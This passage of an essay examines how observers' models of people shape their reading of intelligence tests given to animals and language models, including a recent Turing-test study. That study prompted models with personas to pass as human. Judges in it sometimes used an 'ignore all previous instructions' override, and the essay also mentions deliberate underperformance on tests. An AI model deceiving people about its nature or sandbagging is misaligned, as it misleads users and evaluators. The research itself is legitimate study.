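# How behavioural tests of intelligence depend on the observer's model of people, and how they go wrong

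## The argument and its terms

A behavioural test of intelligence judges an agent by what it does, without examining how it does it. Examples include school exams, IQ tests, puzzles for animals and conversations with an unseen partner, and researchers now give the same kinds of tests to computer programs. Someone must interpret the result, and people usually do so using what they know about other people. When the agent is an animal or a machine, this can lead them to credit it with an ability it lacks or overlook one it has.

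Suppose a student and a computer program sit the same calculus exam and give the same answers, all correct. A careful examiner will conclude that the student can probably also solve a physics problem that needs the same mathematics, explain one of her steps, and notice when an answer makes no sense. The examiner will conclude only that the program can answer questions of this sort. Since the answer sheets are identical, the extra conclusions about the student must come from what the examiner already knows about how students learn, how much they can memorise, and which abilities tend to go together in them.

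One well-supported part of the observer's model of people is that those who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, recount how the psychologist Charles Spearman used this correlation as evidence for a common factor, which he called g, for general intelligence. But a correlation among people is no evidence that the same abilities go together in a program. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) classes inferring broad competence from an AI system's success at a narrow task as a fallacy of composition, and gives the example of people who turn to a companion chatbot in a mental health crisis.

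### Terms

The observer is whoever draws a conclusion about the agent, such as a judge in a conversation, the designer of an exam, or somebody who reads the score in a newspaper. An attribution is the observer's conclusion that the agent has a certain ability or is intelligent. The mechanism is the internal process that produces the agent's behaviour. When the student differentiates a function, the mechanism is what happens in her brain. In the program, it might be a routine for algebra or just a table of stored answers.

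Folk psychology is the everyday model people use to explain and predict what others do. It treats people as having beliefs, goals and skills. A man who sees his neighbour run towards a bus assumes that she wants to catch it and believes she still can. He needs no theory of the brain for this, and he is usually right.

Performance is how well an agent does on a given occasion, and competence is what it is able to do under suitable conditions. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate the difference with two students. One passes by cheating, without knowing the material, while the other knows it but fails because of anxiety. Anxiety here is an auxiliary factor, something outside the ability being tested that lowers performance.

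People can disagree about what counts as "suitable conditions". Millière and Rathkopf point out that a student who cannot solve a problem in her head may solve it at once with pen and paper, and few people would credit the paper with the mathematics. If she needed a calculator, people would disagree, depending on what they thought the exam was for. Competence is therefore relative to which aids and circumstances are counted as fair. Custom has mostly settled this for people, but someone still has to decide it for a new kind of agent.

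The word "intelligence" has no agreed definition. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) survey psychological theories that range from a single general factor to separate intelligences, such as musical and interpersonal intelligence, and call the understanding of intelligence incomplete. Legg and Hutter compared ten definitions by psychologists and found common features: an intelligent agent deals with an environment outside itself, succeeds at something, and copes with situations that nobody could fully foresee. From these features they derived a general definition, which can be paraphrased as the ability to reach varied goals in varied circumstances. The argument below uses the word in this sense.

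The choice of definition determines whether an observer can misread a test score. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring proposed that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Anyone who accepts this cannot misread a score, because the score is not evidence of anything further. Under the broader definition, the observer can be wrong, because any test samples only a few goals and circumstances, and calling the agent intelligent is a claim about all the others. The broader definition does not mention mechanism, but mechanism still matters because it determines what the agent will do in untested circumstances.

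### Three kinds of behavioural test

In a judged conversation, a person exchanges messages with a partner and decides from the replies what sort of partner it is. Alan Turing's 1950 test is the best-known example, but the idea that conversation reveals a mind is much older. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Descartes's view that only the appropriate use of words or other signs, across an open-ended range of circumstances, gives reliable outward evidence of thought. He expected machines to fail at this. A judged conversation has no answer key, so the judge assesses the replies against their own sense of how people talk.

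A scored exam has fixed questions and marking rules, so the judge's whims don't affect the result. But the observer's assumptions still influence which questions a designer picks and how a reader interprets the score. The French psychologist Alfred Binet built the first modern intelligence test in 1905 from thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and comparing weights, and he compared each child's result with those of children the same age. Legg and Hutter note that an IQ score is still a position relative to some group of people. When researchers give such exams to language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, they still compare the results with those of people.

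In experiments on animals, the experimenter cannot tell the subject what to do, a difficulty that the other two mostly avoid. Legg and Hutter explain that the experimenter instead has to steer the animal towards the problem by rewarding certain actions, usually with food. An animal that fails may have been unable to solve the problem, or it may never have learned what the problem was. Experimenters, as sighted primates, may also set rats a needlessly hard task by thinking first of lights and shapes, because rats learn some relationships far more easily by smell than through other senses.

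### The argument in five premises

1. Nobody sees intelligence directly; observers infer it from behaviour.
2. The inference needs an assumption about what produces the behaviour.
3. Observers take that assumption from folk psychology.
4. The assumption is reliable only where the agent resembles people in the relevant respects.
5. Some agents do not resemble people in those respects. They can show the behaviour without the ability, or have the ability and show it in other behaviour.

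It follows that an observer can attribute intelligence to an agent that lacks it, or fail to attribute it to an agent that has it. Only evidence about particular tests and agents can show how often each error happens.

Researchers cannot observe intelligence directly, even when they examine brains or the internal states of language models. To say that some pattern inside a model represents a belief, they need to see what the model does when they change that pattern. Internal evidence still narrows the possible explanations of behaviour a good deal.

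An assumption is needed because one result can have several causes. In a standard test, children hear that somebody moved a boy called Maxi's chocolate to another cupboard while he was away, and they say where he will look for it. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) observe that a language model may answer correctly because it keeps track of what Maxi believes, because the test and its answer were in its training text, or because superficial cues in the wording point to the right answer. Failures are just as ambiguous. According to *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), a low score on a memory test may come from the impairment the test is meant to detect, poor concentration, refusal to engage or deliberate underperformance. Neuropsychologists therefore check whether a score reflects the ability at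 all before they interpret it, using indicators that do not depend on the score.

The premise that observers fill the gap with folk psychology is an empirical claim, and the one most open to exceptions. Laboratory work supports it for ordinary people. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people project human difficulty onto AI: they treat a failure at something easy for people, or a success at something hard for people, as strong evidence of how good the system is overall. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) gives an example of observers inferring that a program that learned from rewards aimed to reach an exit "as safely as possible", though nothing in its rewards concerned safety. An engineer who built the program, or a zoologist after twenty years with one species, may well start from a different model. The premise therefore describes a strong habit that training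 can weaken, but is too strong as a law.

An agent needs to resemble people only "in the relevant respects", so a candidate for the calculus exam need not have hands. The relevant respect is memory. A student cannot memorise a million worked solutions, so her success with unfamiliar questions indicates a method, but a program may have no such limit. The same applies to exams that psychologists have calibrated statistically. *Position* (2025) argues that a language model does not belong to the population used for the calibration, such as English-speaking adults, so its score need not have the usual meaning. An observer who treats an unfamiliar agent as a person may still reach a true conclusion, but only by luck. It is often hard to know beforehand which respects are relevant.

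Chess programs show that an agent can produce the expected behaviour without the ability it is taken to show. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes how many people in the 1970s thought that chess involved the whole of rational thought, and that a machine would need general abilities such as planning and learning to play it. People do use these abilities to play chess, but programmers built strong chess programs that worked by searching through possible moves and were useless at anything else. For the opposite case, ability without the expected behaviour, Millière and Rathkopf cite the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a mark on an animal and watches whether it uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. An animal might recognise itself but leave the mark alone because it does not care about it. This example shows only that such a case is possible, because removing the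 mark is the behaviour that would have been evidence of self-recognition.

### The two errors

Over-attribution is crediting an agent with an ability it lacks, and under-attribution is denying or overlooking an ability it has. An observer can also be right, either in crediting an ability or in denying one, which makes four cases.

| | Observer attributes the ability | Observer does not attribute the ability |
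|---|---|---|
| Ability present | A student who understands calculus passes the exam, and the examiner concludes that she understands it. | Under-attribution: a rat that learns readily by smell fails a task with coloured lights, and the experimenter concludes that it cannot learn. |
| Ability absent | Over-attribution: a student copies every answer from his neighbour, and the examiner concludes that he understands calculus. | A pocket calculator gives the right sums, and nobody concludes that it could plan a household budget. |

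Both errors occur with real machines. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its response to another, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. People who saw a model work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic. That expectation would have been reasonable for a person, but Llama-2, a model from 2023, got the economic question right and the arithmetic wrong. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports earlier findings of the opposite error, in which people underestimate the reliability of an object detector when it fails on images that look easy to them.

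Without better evidence, an observer who tries to avoid one error will make more of the other. For example, an observer who never credited machines with abilities would avoid all over-attribution but would overlook every ability a machine had.

### How far a result should move an opinion

Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes it possible to say exactly where the observer's assumption enters. It takes its simplest form with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a hypothesis mean that it is three times as probable as its rival, which is a probability of 75%. For the hypotheses that an agent has an ability and that it lacks it, the rule is:

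posterior odds = prior odds × P(behaviour, if the agent has the ability) ÷ P(behaviour, if the agent lacks it)

The prior odds are the odds before the test, the posterior odds are those after it, and P stands for probability.

The calculus exam example can be worked through with invented numbers. The examiner starts with even odds that the student understands calculus. A student who understands it would pass with probability 0.9, and one who does not would pass with probability 0.03, by luck or by cheating. The ratio of these probabilities is 30, so a pass moves the odds to 30 to 1, or about 97%. A program that has the ability would also pass with probability 0.9, but one that lacks it might still pass with probability 0.6, because it may have stored answers to very similar questions. The ratio is then 1.5, so a pass moves even odds only to 3 to 2, or 60%. An observer who applies the student's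 numbers to the program will be about 97% confident that it has the ability, when 60% is justified.

The conclusion also depends on the prior. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 9 that the program understood calculus would end at 1 to 6, or about 14%. Two people can therefore agree on every answer and how to weigh it, and still disagree about how likely the program is to understand calculus.

The same reasoning applies to failure. Suppose that a person who has some ability fails a test of it with probability 0.1, and a person who lacks it fails with probability 0.9. If a person was equally likely to have or lack the ability before the test, a failure leaves a 10% chance that they have it. An animal that has the ability might fail with probability 0.6, because it has no interest in the reward or has not understood the task. If an animal without the ability also fails with probability 0.9,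 the likelihood ratio is two thirds, and from the same even odds a failure leaves a 40% chance that the animal has the ability. An experimenter who interprets the animal's failure as if it were a person's would put that chance at only 10%.

In both examples the error comes from a wrong estimate of how often an agent without the ability would succeed, or how often an agent with it would fail. The test itself does not supply these rates. Teachers know them roughly for students from long experience. For an unfamiliar animal or a new program, nobody may have measured them, and the rates that come to mind are those for people.

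## How people model other people, and apply the same model to other agents

The third premise is that observers who need an assumption about what produced some behaviour take it from folk psychology. Testing this requires knowing how people understand one another, whether they judge intelligence in the same way, and whether they still do so when the agent is a moving shape or a computer program. Watt (1998), in *Seeing things as people*, asks the psychological question of how people decide in practice whether something has a mind, and sets aside the long-standing philosophical question of whether anyone can know that other people have minds.

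### Four accounts of how people understand each other

Suppose a woman stops at her front door, pats her pockets and walks back to her car. A neighbour concludes that she thinks she left her keys there. There are four main accounts of how he reaches that conclusion.

John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of the argument from analogy in 1865. The neighbour knows from his own case that arriving home without his keys makes him think of where he left them, and that he goes back to the car because of this thought. He can see only the woman's circumstances and behaviour, and he infers that a similar thought connects them. Critics object that he is generalising from a single case, his own. The argument also weakens as the other agent becomes less like him. Mill credited other people with feelings partly because they had bodies like his, so someone who followed him strictly would find little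 reason to credit a computer program with a mind, however well it talked.

Other philosophers compare folk psychology to a scientific theory, a view called the theory-theory. Just as a doctor explains a fever by an infection she cannot see, the neighbour explains the walk to the car by a belief and a desire he cannot see. He no longer depends on his own case, because he is justified by the success of such explanations with many other people, though they may not work for a different kind of agent.

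Simulation theorists think the neighbour doesn't need a theory. He imagines standing at the door with empty pockets, decides what he would do, and attributes that decision to the woman. This would explain why people can predict decisions without being able to state any psychological laws. We should also expect him to make mistakes when he fails to set aside his own knowledge or tastes. And he can simulate only agents that make decisions roughly as he does.

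The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a method of prediction he called the intentional stance. The observer treats the agent as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever best achieves those goals given those beliefs. Dennett contrasted this with predicting from physics, or from what a thing's makers designed it to do, as people do with alarm clocks. An opponent who assumes that a chess program is trying to win can often predict that it will take an undefended queen, while nobody can predict its next move by tracing currents through its circuits. Whether successful prediction of this kind is all there is to having a mind is a separate question.

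Dennett's intentional stance is the easiest of the four methods to extend to machines, because it does not require the agent to resemble a person inside. But it does not specify when people will adopt it. Watt argues that anthropomorphism, the tendency to ascribe human characteristics to non-human things, fills this gap, because it makes people more inclined to take the stance towards some things than others.

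### Working back from a path to a goal

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. An observer sees what the agent did and works back to the goal, which is why they call the process inverse planning. It has four steps:

1. List the goals that the agent might have, and give each a prior probability.
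2. For each goal, work out what every available route would cost. In their mazes a straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step about 1.4.
3. Turn the costs into probabilities, assuming that the agent usually takes a cheap route but sometimes makes mistakes.
4. Use Bayes' rule to find how probable each goal is, given the route that the agent took.

The last step can be written as

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

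where the upright bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to".

A small maze shows how this works. An agent stands to the left of a wall that has an upper gap and a lower gap. Goal A is at the upper right and goal B at the lower right. A is 8 steps away through the upper gap and 10 through the lower one, and for B the distances are the other way round. For the third step, the observer can use the rule

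P(route) ∝ exp(−β × length of route)

where β measures how reliably the agent picks the shorter route. Baker and colleagues apply such a rule to each move, but applying it once to the whole route keeps the arithmetic short. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. If β is 1.1, each extra step makes a route about a third as likely, so a detour of two steps is a ninth as likely as the direct route, and the agent goes the short way 90% of the time. An agent with the higher value can be called careful, and one that chooses at random careless.

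| Probability of taking the upper gap | Careful agent | Careless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Heading for A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Heading for B | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The observer starts with even odds between the two goals and sees the agent go through the upper gap. If he assumes the agent is careful, he should be 90% confident it is heading for A. If he assumes it is careless, he should stay at 50%, because a careless agent chooses a gap at random whatever its goal. If he thinks it equally likely to be careful or careless, he should be 70% confident it is heading for A.

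Now suppose the agent walks on to B. The observer knows where it ended up, so he can use the route as evidence of its skill. A careful agent heading for B would have taken the upper gap with probability 0.1, and a careless one with probability 0.5, so the probability that the agent is careful falls from 50% to 17%. But the agent may have set out for A and changed its mind. If agents switch goals after the wall 10% of the time, the probability falls only to about 26%. The observer's opinions of the agent's skill and goals therefore each depend on what he assumes about the other.

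Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way. Sixteen participants watched circles move through mazes containing three possible goals and rated how likely each goal was. Their average ratings correlated at 0.97 with the calculation when it allowed for changes of goal, and at 0.82 when it assumed a single fixed goal. But a much simpler rule, that an agent is heading for whatever it has just moved towards, reached 0.96. The calculation did better than this rule mainly when the latest moves fitted goals A and B equally well but the agent had earlier walked around a wall instead of through a hole in it, which was the shortest way to B. In these cases people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas the simple rule made them about equally likely. So people can use the whole path, although on most paths the simple rule would work just as well.

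These participants did not have to decide whether the circles had goals, because the experimenters had told them that they were watching members of an intelligent alien species. The calculation also assumes a goal and only works out which one is likely, so it would give a 90% probability that a ball that happened to roll through the upper gap was heading for A. Baker and colleagues suggest extending their framework to cover whether something is an agent at all.

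An observer who reasons like this needs more than the idea of a rational agent. He also has to assume which goals the agent might have, how probable each one is, and how often agents make mistakes. When the agent is unfamiliar, he is likely to take these assumptions from his model of people, as with the pass rates in the calculus example.

### Good planning and good luck

Knowing an agent's goal isn't enough to judge how intelligent it is, because an agent can reach a goal by planning well or by being lucky. Suppose a mouse is looking for a treat that is equally likely to be on any of eight hidden squares. Six are in a large room and two in a small one, the rooms are two steps away on opposite sides, and the mouse can see a whole room on reaching it. On average, it needs three steps to find the treat if it tries the large room first and five if it tries the small room first. A mouse that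 goes straight to the small room and finds the treat there has therefore planned badly but been lucky.

Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Outcome or Strategy?*, showed people animations of simulated mice searching mazes for a treat and asked them to rate each mouse's intelligence from 1 to 5. Twelve people gave efficient mice an average of 4.7 when the treat turned up early and 4.6 when it did not. Lucky mice, which succeeded quickly because the researchers had given them correct, hidden information about where the treat was, averaged 3.9. Forgetful mice, which moved more or less at random, averaged 1.6. These observers were therefore mainly judging how the mice searched rather than how soon they succeeded.

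A second experiment, with 30 people recruited online, gave a more mixed result. In about half the films, the action stopped before the mouse found anything. Nineteen people based their ratings on the quality of the search. The other 11 rated efficient mice about 1.5 points higher when the mice were lucky, and gave good and bad choices similar scores when a film stopped early. The researchers formed these groups by statistically clustering a small sample, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

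*Plans or Outcomes* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison in three experiments and found that observers used both planning and outcome as signs of intelligence. They still credited good planning when they never saw the outcome. The weight a person gave to each correlated with cognitive reflection, the ability to question a tempting first answer. An earlier thesis based on five experiments, *Attributed Intelligence* (Kryven, 2018), found that people who planned less well themselves were more likely to judge by outcome. This fits the simulation theorists' view that observers assess a plan by working out what they would have done.

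This matters for behavioural tests because a test score records only outcomes. Someone who reads that a program scored 80% cannot compare its method with a good one, even if they would make that comparison for a mouse they watched in a maze.

### Moving shapes and talking programs

People apply this way of thinking to things that look nothing like them. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a box with an opening. Most viewers described it as a story in which one shape chased or bullied another. According to research that Baker and colleagues review, adults get the impression that the shapes in such films have mental states, even when told not to interpret the movements that way. Infants of six to twelve months expect a moving shape to take an efficient route to its goal, and to change its route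 when an obstacle disappears.

However, saying that a triangle "chases" a disc may just be the shortest way to describe the film, and few viewers would expect the triangle to have other human abilities, such as doing well in an exam. The experiment shows how readily people describe shapes as having goals. It is weaker evidence that they believe these descriptions, and it does not show that they would rely on the triangle for anything.

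In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that people anthropomorphise more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind, when they want social contact, and when they want to understand and predict something that puzzles them. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) applies the theory to technology whose workings are hidden, and suggests that people interpret its behaviour through their own experience because that is what they can most easily draw on. A program that converses fluently seems to meet all three conditions. It uses language, which people otherwise encounter almost only from each other; it offers company; and its users cannot see how it produces its replies.

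*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that AI systems differ in practice from most other things people treat as human, because people act on the systems' suggestions and assess them much as they would a colleague's. Unlike thinking of a car as stubborn, which is harmless, expecting a program to have a colleague's range of competence can lead someone to give it work it cannot do.

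### Predicting what a language model can do

Vafa and colleagues give an invented example of how this can go wrong. Two programs answer every arithmetic question correctly. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler, single-variable calculus. A user who has tried both may rightly use the first only for arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics. He then asks the second questions it gets wrong, so the more capable program makes more mistakes in use.

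To find out how people draw such conclusions, the researchers used their survey of what people expected before and after seeing a language model's answer to another question. They call the pattern in these changes the human generalization function. For most random pairs of questions, seeing one answer did not change what people expected of the other, so the researchers focused on pairs that were more likely to matter. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict from the text which answers would change people's expectations. Given one pair that had changed expectations and one that had not, BERT would rank them correctly about 81% of the time. Predictions based only on whether the first answer was right would do so 60% of the time, and guessing 50%. People's expectations therefore follow a regular pattern that depends on what the questions are about.

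BERT also predicted that people would revise their expectations more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). In one example, a correct answer to an easy question about colour would hardly change what people expected on a hard chemistry question, while a wrong answer would be more likely to change it. This is sensible when judging a person, since someone who fails an easy question will usually fail a hard one too. But Vafa and colleagues did not ask participants to judge people as well, so their data alone cannot show that the expectations come from a model of people. Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that people project human difficulty onto AI is stronger evidence that they do.

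Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well eight language models would serve users with these expectations. For a user who relies on a model whenever he thinks it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a user who relies on it only when he is at least 99% confident, so that errors count much more heavily, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, while Alpaca, a far smaller model, scored 0.392. The gap is small, the researchers used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs instead of direct reports, and all eight models are now old. The result still shows how a more capable system can serve a cautious user worse, if its successes make him too confident about the questions it will fail.

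*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) more directly compares what people expect of a program with what they do themselves. Participants made choices in a series of decision problems and predicted what GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, would choose on behalf of a human user. The researchers scored the average prediction from 0, if it matched the average human choice, to 1, if it matched GPT-4o's. For example, if people chose 40 on average and GPT-4o chose 60, a prediction of 50 would score 0.5. The predictions were substantially closer to the human choices than to GPT-4o's.

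The researchers conclude that people overestimate how similar GPT-4o is to them. Simulation would produce this result, but so would ignorance. A participant who knows nothing about GPT-4o's choices has no better starting point than what people choose, and starting there is reasonable if he then learns from experience. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people begin with a model of people, but it does not show how quickly they would give it up.

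### Whether experts learn a separate model

The premise looks weakest for experts, such as engineers who have spent years testing language models. Some evidence suggests that people can adjust their assumptions about an agent. In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues told participants that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go, and the participants' judgements then fitted a lower value of β, as if they were assuming more erratic agents. This task was also harder than the first, so the instruction may not have been the only cause. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* reviews evidence that ordinary people can also recognise behaviour that involves little planning, such as following a habit or a script, much as a program might read its answers from a table.

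Strong chess players, for example, model programs separately from people. They call a move a "computer move" if a program would find it and a person would hardly consider it, and they become suspicious when a human opponent plays too many. They could not make this distinction if they expected programs to choose moves as people do. But they have had decades of practice against programs, with a clear result at the end of every game.

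*Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* argues that experts are also under pressure to anthropomorphise. Epley and his colleagues theorise that people anthropomorphise partly because they want to feel competent. The paper infers that researchers and engineers who must constantly demonstrate competence should be prone to it, but reports no measurements of experts to confirm this. Watt argues that scientists' own common-sense psychology also influences their theories of the mind. If so, training in the subject would not fully protect them from anthropomorphising.

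None of this work compares experts with novices on the same predictions. Researchers could do so with Vafa and colleagues' procedure, by showing engineers and laypeople the same answers from a language model and checking whose expectations of its other answers were more accurate. They would need to repeat the test with a model that neither group had used, because an engineer may have memorised the faults of one system without learning anything that applies to the next. Until someone runs such a test, the best-supported version of the third premise is that observers start with folk psychology and move away from it only as far as experience with a particular kind of agent has corrected them. Most people who read about a new program's test score have had no such experience with it.

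## The human judge as the measuring instrument in Turing's test

In most behavioural tests, the observer interprets a score after the test, but in the one the mathematician Alan Turing proposed, the observer's verdict is the score, because a machine does well if a human judge takes it for a person. Researchers can study how that verdict depends on the judge's model of people by recording what judges ask and why they reach their verdicts.

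### The chess game and the imitation game

Turing described the first version of his test in a 1948 report, while newspapers were arguing over whether the new computers were "electronic brains". It needed three people, A, B and C. A and C were rather poor chess players. B worked a "paper machine", choosing moves by following written rules with pencil and paper, as a computer would. C sat in another room and played either A or the paper machine, without knowing which. Turing thought C might find it hard to tell, and wrote that he had done an experiment of this kind. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, quotes his remark that playing such a machine felt like pitting one's wits against "something alive".

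Turing headed this part of the report "Intelligence as an emotional concept" and wrote that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their "own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If they can explain and predict what it does, or see little plan in it, they are not tempted to call it intelligent. Two people can therefore disagree about the same machine if one of them has worked out its rules. Turing may have wanted C to be a poor player because a strong one might have recognised the rules behind the moves.

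The better-known version, from 1950, replaces chess with conversation. It begins as a party game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions in writing. The interrogator has to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead him and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine. He proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with whether some imaginable computer would do well in this game. The interrogator may ask about almost anything and should be an average person, not an expert on computers. According to Proudfoot, a machine does well if it fools the interrogator at least as often as the man does when he pretends to be a woman.

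Turing also predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. This was only a forecast, though people often quote it as a 30% pass mark for the machine.

### Three readings of a pass

Philosophers disagree about why success in this game should count as intelligence, and therefore about what it would mean for the judge to be wrong.

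Ned Block stated the behaviourist reading in 1981, in order to attack it. On this reading, intelligence is a standing tendency to "produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses to a sequence of verbal stimuli", whatever the stimuli are, so a machine that would reply sensibly to anything counts as intelligent, however it produces the replies. The judge can still be wrong about whether a machine has this tendency, because he sees only a few minutes of conversation and the machine might have talked nonsense if he had changed the subject. He may also have found sense in replies that had none.

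Proudfoot objects that a behaviourist would have had no reason to design the game as Turing did. The game tests whether the interrogator is fooled, which measures the machine's behaviour only indirectly, because the interrogator may be gullible or the programmer lucky. Setting the machine a series of tasks would have been simpler, with no need for deception or a human rival. A behaviourist could answer that nobody has a marking scheme for sensible conversation, so a human interrogator is the best available gauge. The human rival would then show how often the interrogator errs, but this answer doesn't explain why the game involves deception.

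James Moor holds that a pass in a rigorous test would give "good inductive grounds for attributing intelligence or thinking" to the machine. For Moor, thinking consists of inner processes, and the conversation is evidence of them. In line with the theory-theory, he infers other people's thinking because it explains their actions, and he sees no reason he could not learn about a computer's thinking in the same way. On this view, a judge can reason well from the conversation and still be wrong, because the machine might converse like a person but lack the inner processes.

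Proudfoot rejects this reading as well. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing's colleague Max Newman said that the judge was not allowed to go behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method, and Turing agreed. Turing also said that once people can see cause and effect at work in a brain, they regard it as "unimaginative donkey-work" rather than thinking. These remarks count against Moor's interpretation of Turing. People can still use the test as Moor does, because a rule against looking inside the machine limits the judge's evidence but doesn't change what that evidence supports.

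Proudfoot's own reading treats intelligence as response-dependent, as some philosophers treat colour. On such a theory of colour, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. The view of computers that she finds in Turing can be put like this:

A computer is intelligent if, in an unrestricted imitation game in the actual world, an average interrogator finds that it appears intelligent.

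"Unrestricted" means the interrogator may ask about almost anything. The words "in the actual world" exclude machines that could exist only in a thought experiment, such as one with a stored reply for every possible conversation. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a computer that fails the game may still be intelligent.

On this reading, a judge can still make some mistakes. Just as a white wall looks red under a red lamp, a machine may appear intelligent only because the conversation kept to one topic or the judge was unusually credulous. It is also a mistake to conclude from a machine's failure that it is not intelligent. But an average judge in an unrestricted game cannot be wrong to call the machine intelligent, because on this reading a machine is intelligent if it appears so to such a judge under those conditions. In this respect the reading resembles Boring's definition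 of intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. The behaviourist and inductive readings both allow every judge in a fair game to be wrong, so over-attribution is a serious risk only on those readings.

The response-dependent reading also assumes that a judge who takes a machine for a person finds it intelligent. Experiments can show whether judges do.

### What judges ask and why they decide

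Watt argues that the game draws on naive, or folk, psychology. The judge treats the hidden partner much as he would any stranger, so Watt calls the game a "common-sense test for a mind" and denies that it is scientific. If Watt is right, we should expect judges to rely on the cues they use with people, and to misjudge a machine that supplies those cues.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, *PNAS*, May 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. Each participant played four games as the judge and four as the hidden person. The researchers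 analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

Two language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, played under two sets of instructions. In the shorter set, the researchers told the models to convince the judge that they were human and gave some background, such as recent news. The longer set added a persona: an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers picked this persona because it did best in a pilot study. As a check on the judges, the researchers also included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple written rules.

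| How often judges chose the machine as the human | Students | Prolific | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges who guessed would choose the machine half the time. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its rate is not significantly below 50%, which is a lenient standard when there are few games. LLaMa with the persona won 49 of its 108 games against students, or 45%, with an uncertainty of about nine percentage points either way. It counted as a pass even though its true rate could have been 40%. GPT-4.5's 73% is much stronger evidence, because its rate was significantly above 50% in both groups.

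The two groups also judged the same machines differently. Without the persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor LLaMa scored significantly below 50% with Prolific judges, but both did with students. The students may have had an advantage because they could ask about campus life, and they were more likely to ask logic and maths questions. Given Turing's remark about the observer's training, we should expect such a difference. But it complicates the response-dependent reading, which needs to specify who counts as an average interrogator.

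Judges made small talk in 61% of games, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic. When they explained their verdicts, they most often cited the style of the language (27%), such as a typing mistake, and the flow of the conversation (23%), rather than knowledge or reasoning. Some judges could say only that one partner felt right.

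The questions people would naturally ask a stranger were often poor at distinguishing humans from machines. Judges who asked about the weather or human experiences were among the least accurate, perhaps because language models learn from so much human writing on these subjects. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, though few judges tried this, and those who did may have been more skilful anyway. Verdicts based on what a partner didn't know were also among the most accurate, because language models tend to know things that most people do not.

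Critics of Turing's test have long objected that human judges are too easily impressed. They point to the ELIZA effect, the tendency to ascribe human qualities to a simple program, as people did with the original ELIZA. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) calls the imitation game "a test of the gullibility of the observer". Some of the judges who chose ELIZA as the human may have been gullible or inattentive. But when Jones and Bergen looked at the conversations, they found that many judges had chosen it because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI system. These judges were relying on a model of machines as well as a model of people. Their model of machines was out of date or too narrow, since it did not include a crude program from the 1960s.

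Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute conversations and 205 people from Prolific, because five minutes might be too short. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5, the newest model in the study, from August 2025. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. LLaMa had won 65% against Prolific judges in the shorter games, so the extra time may have helped a little, but judges still did no better than chance against either language model. Jones and Bergen suggest that future tests could recruit experts, pay judges for correct answers, or let them practise with feedback.

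### People taken for machines

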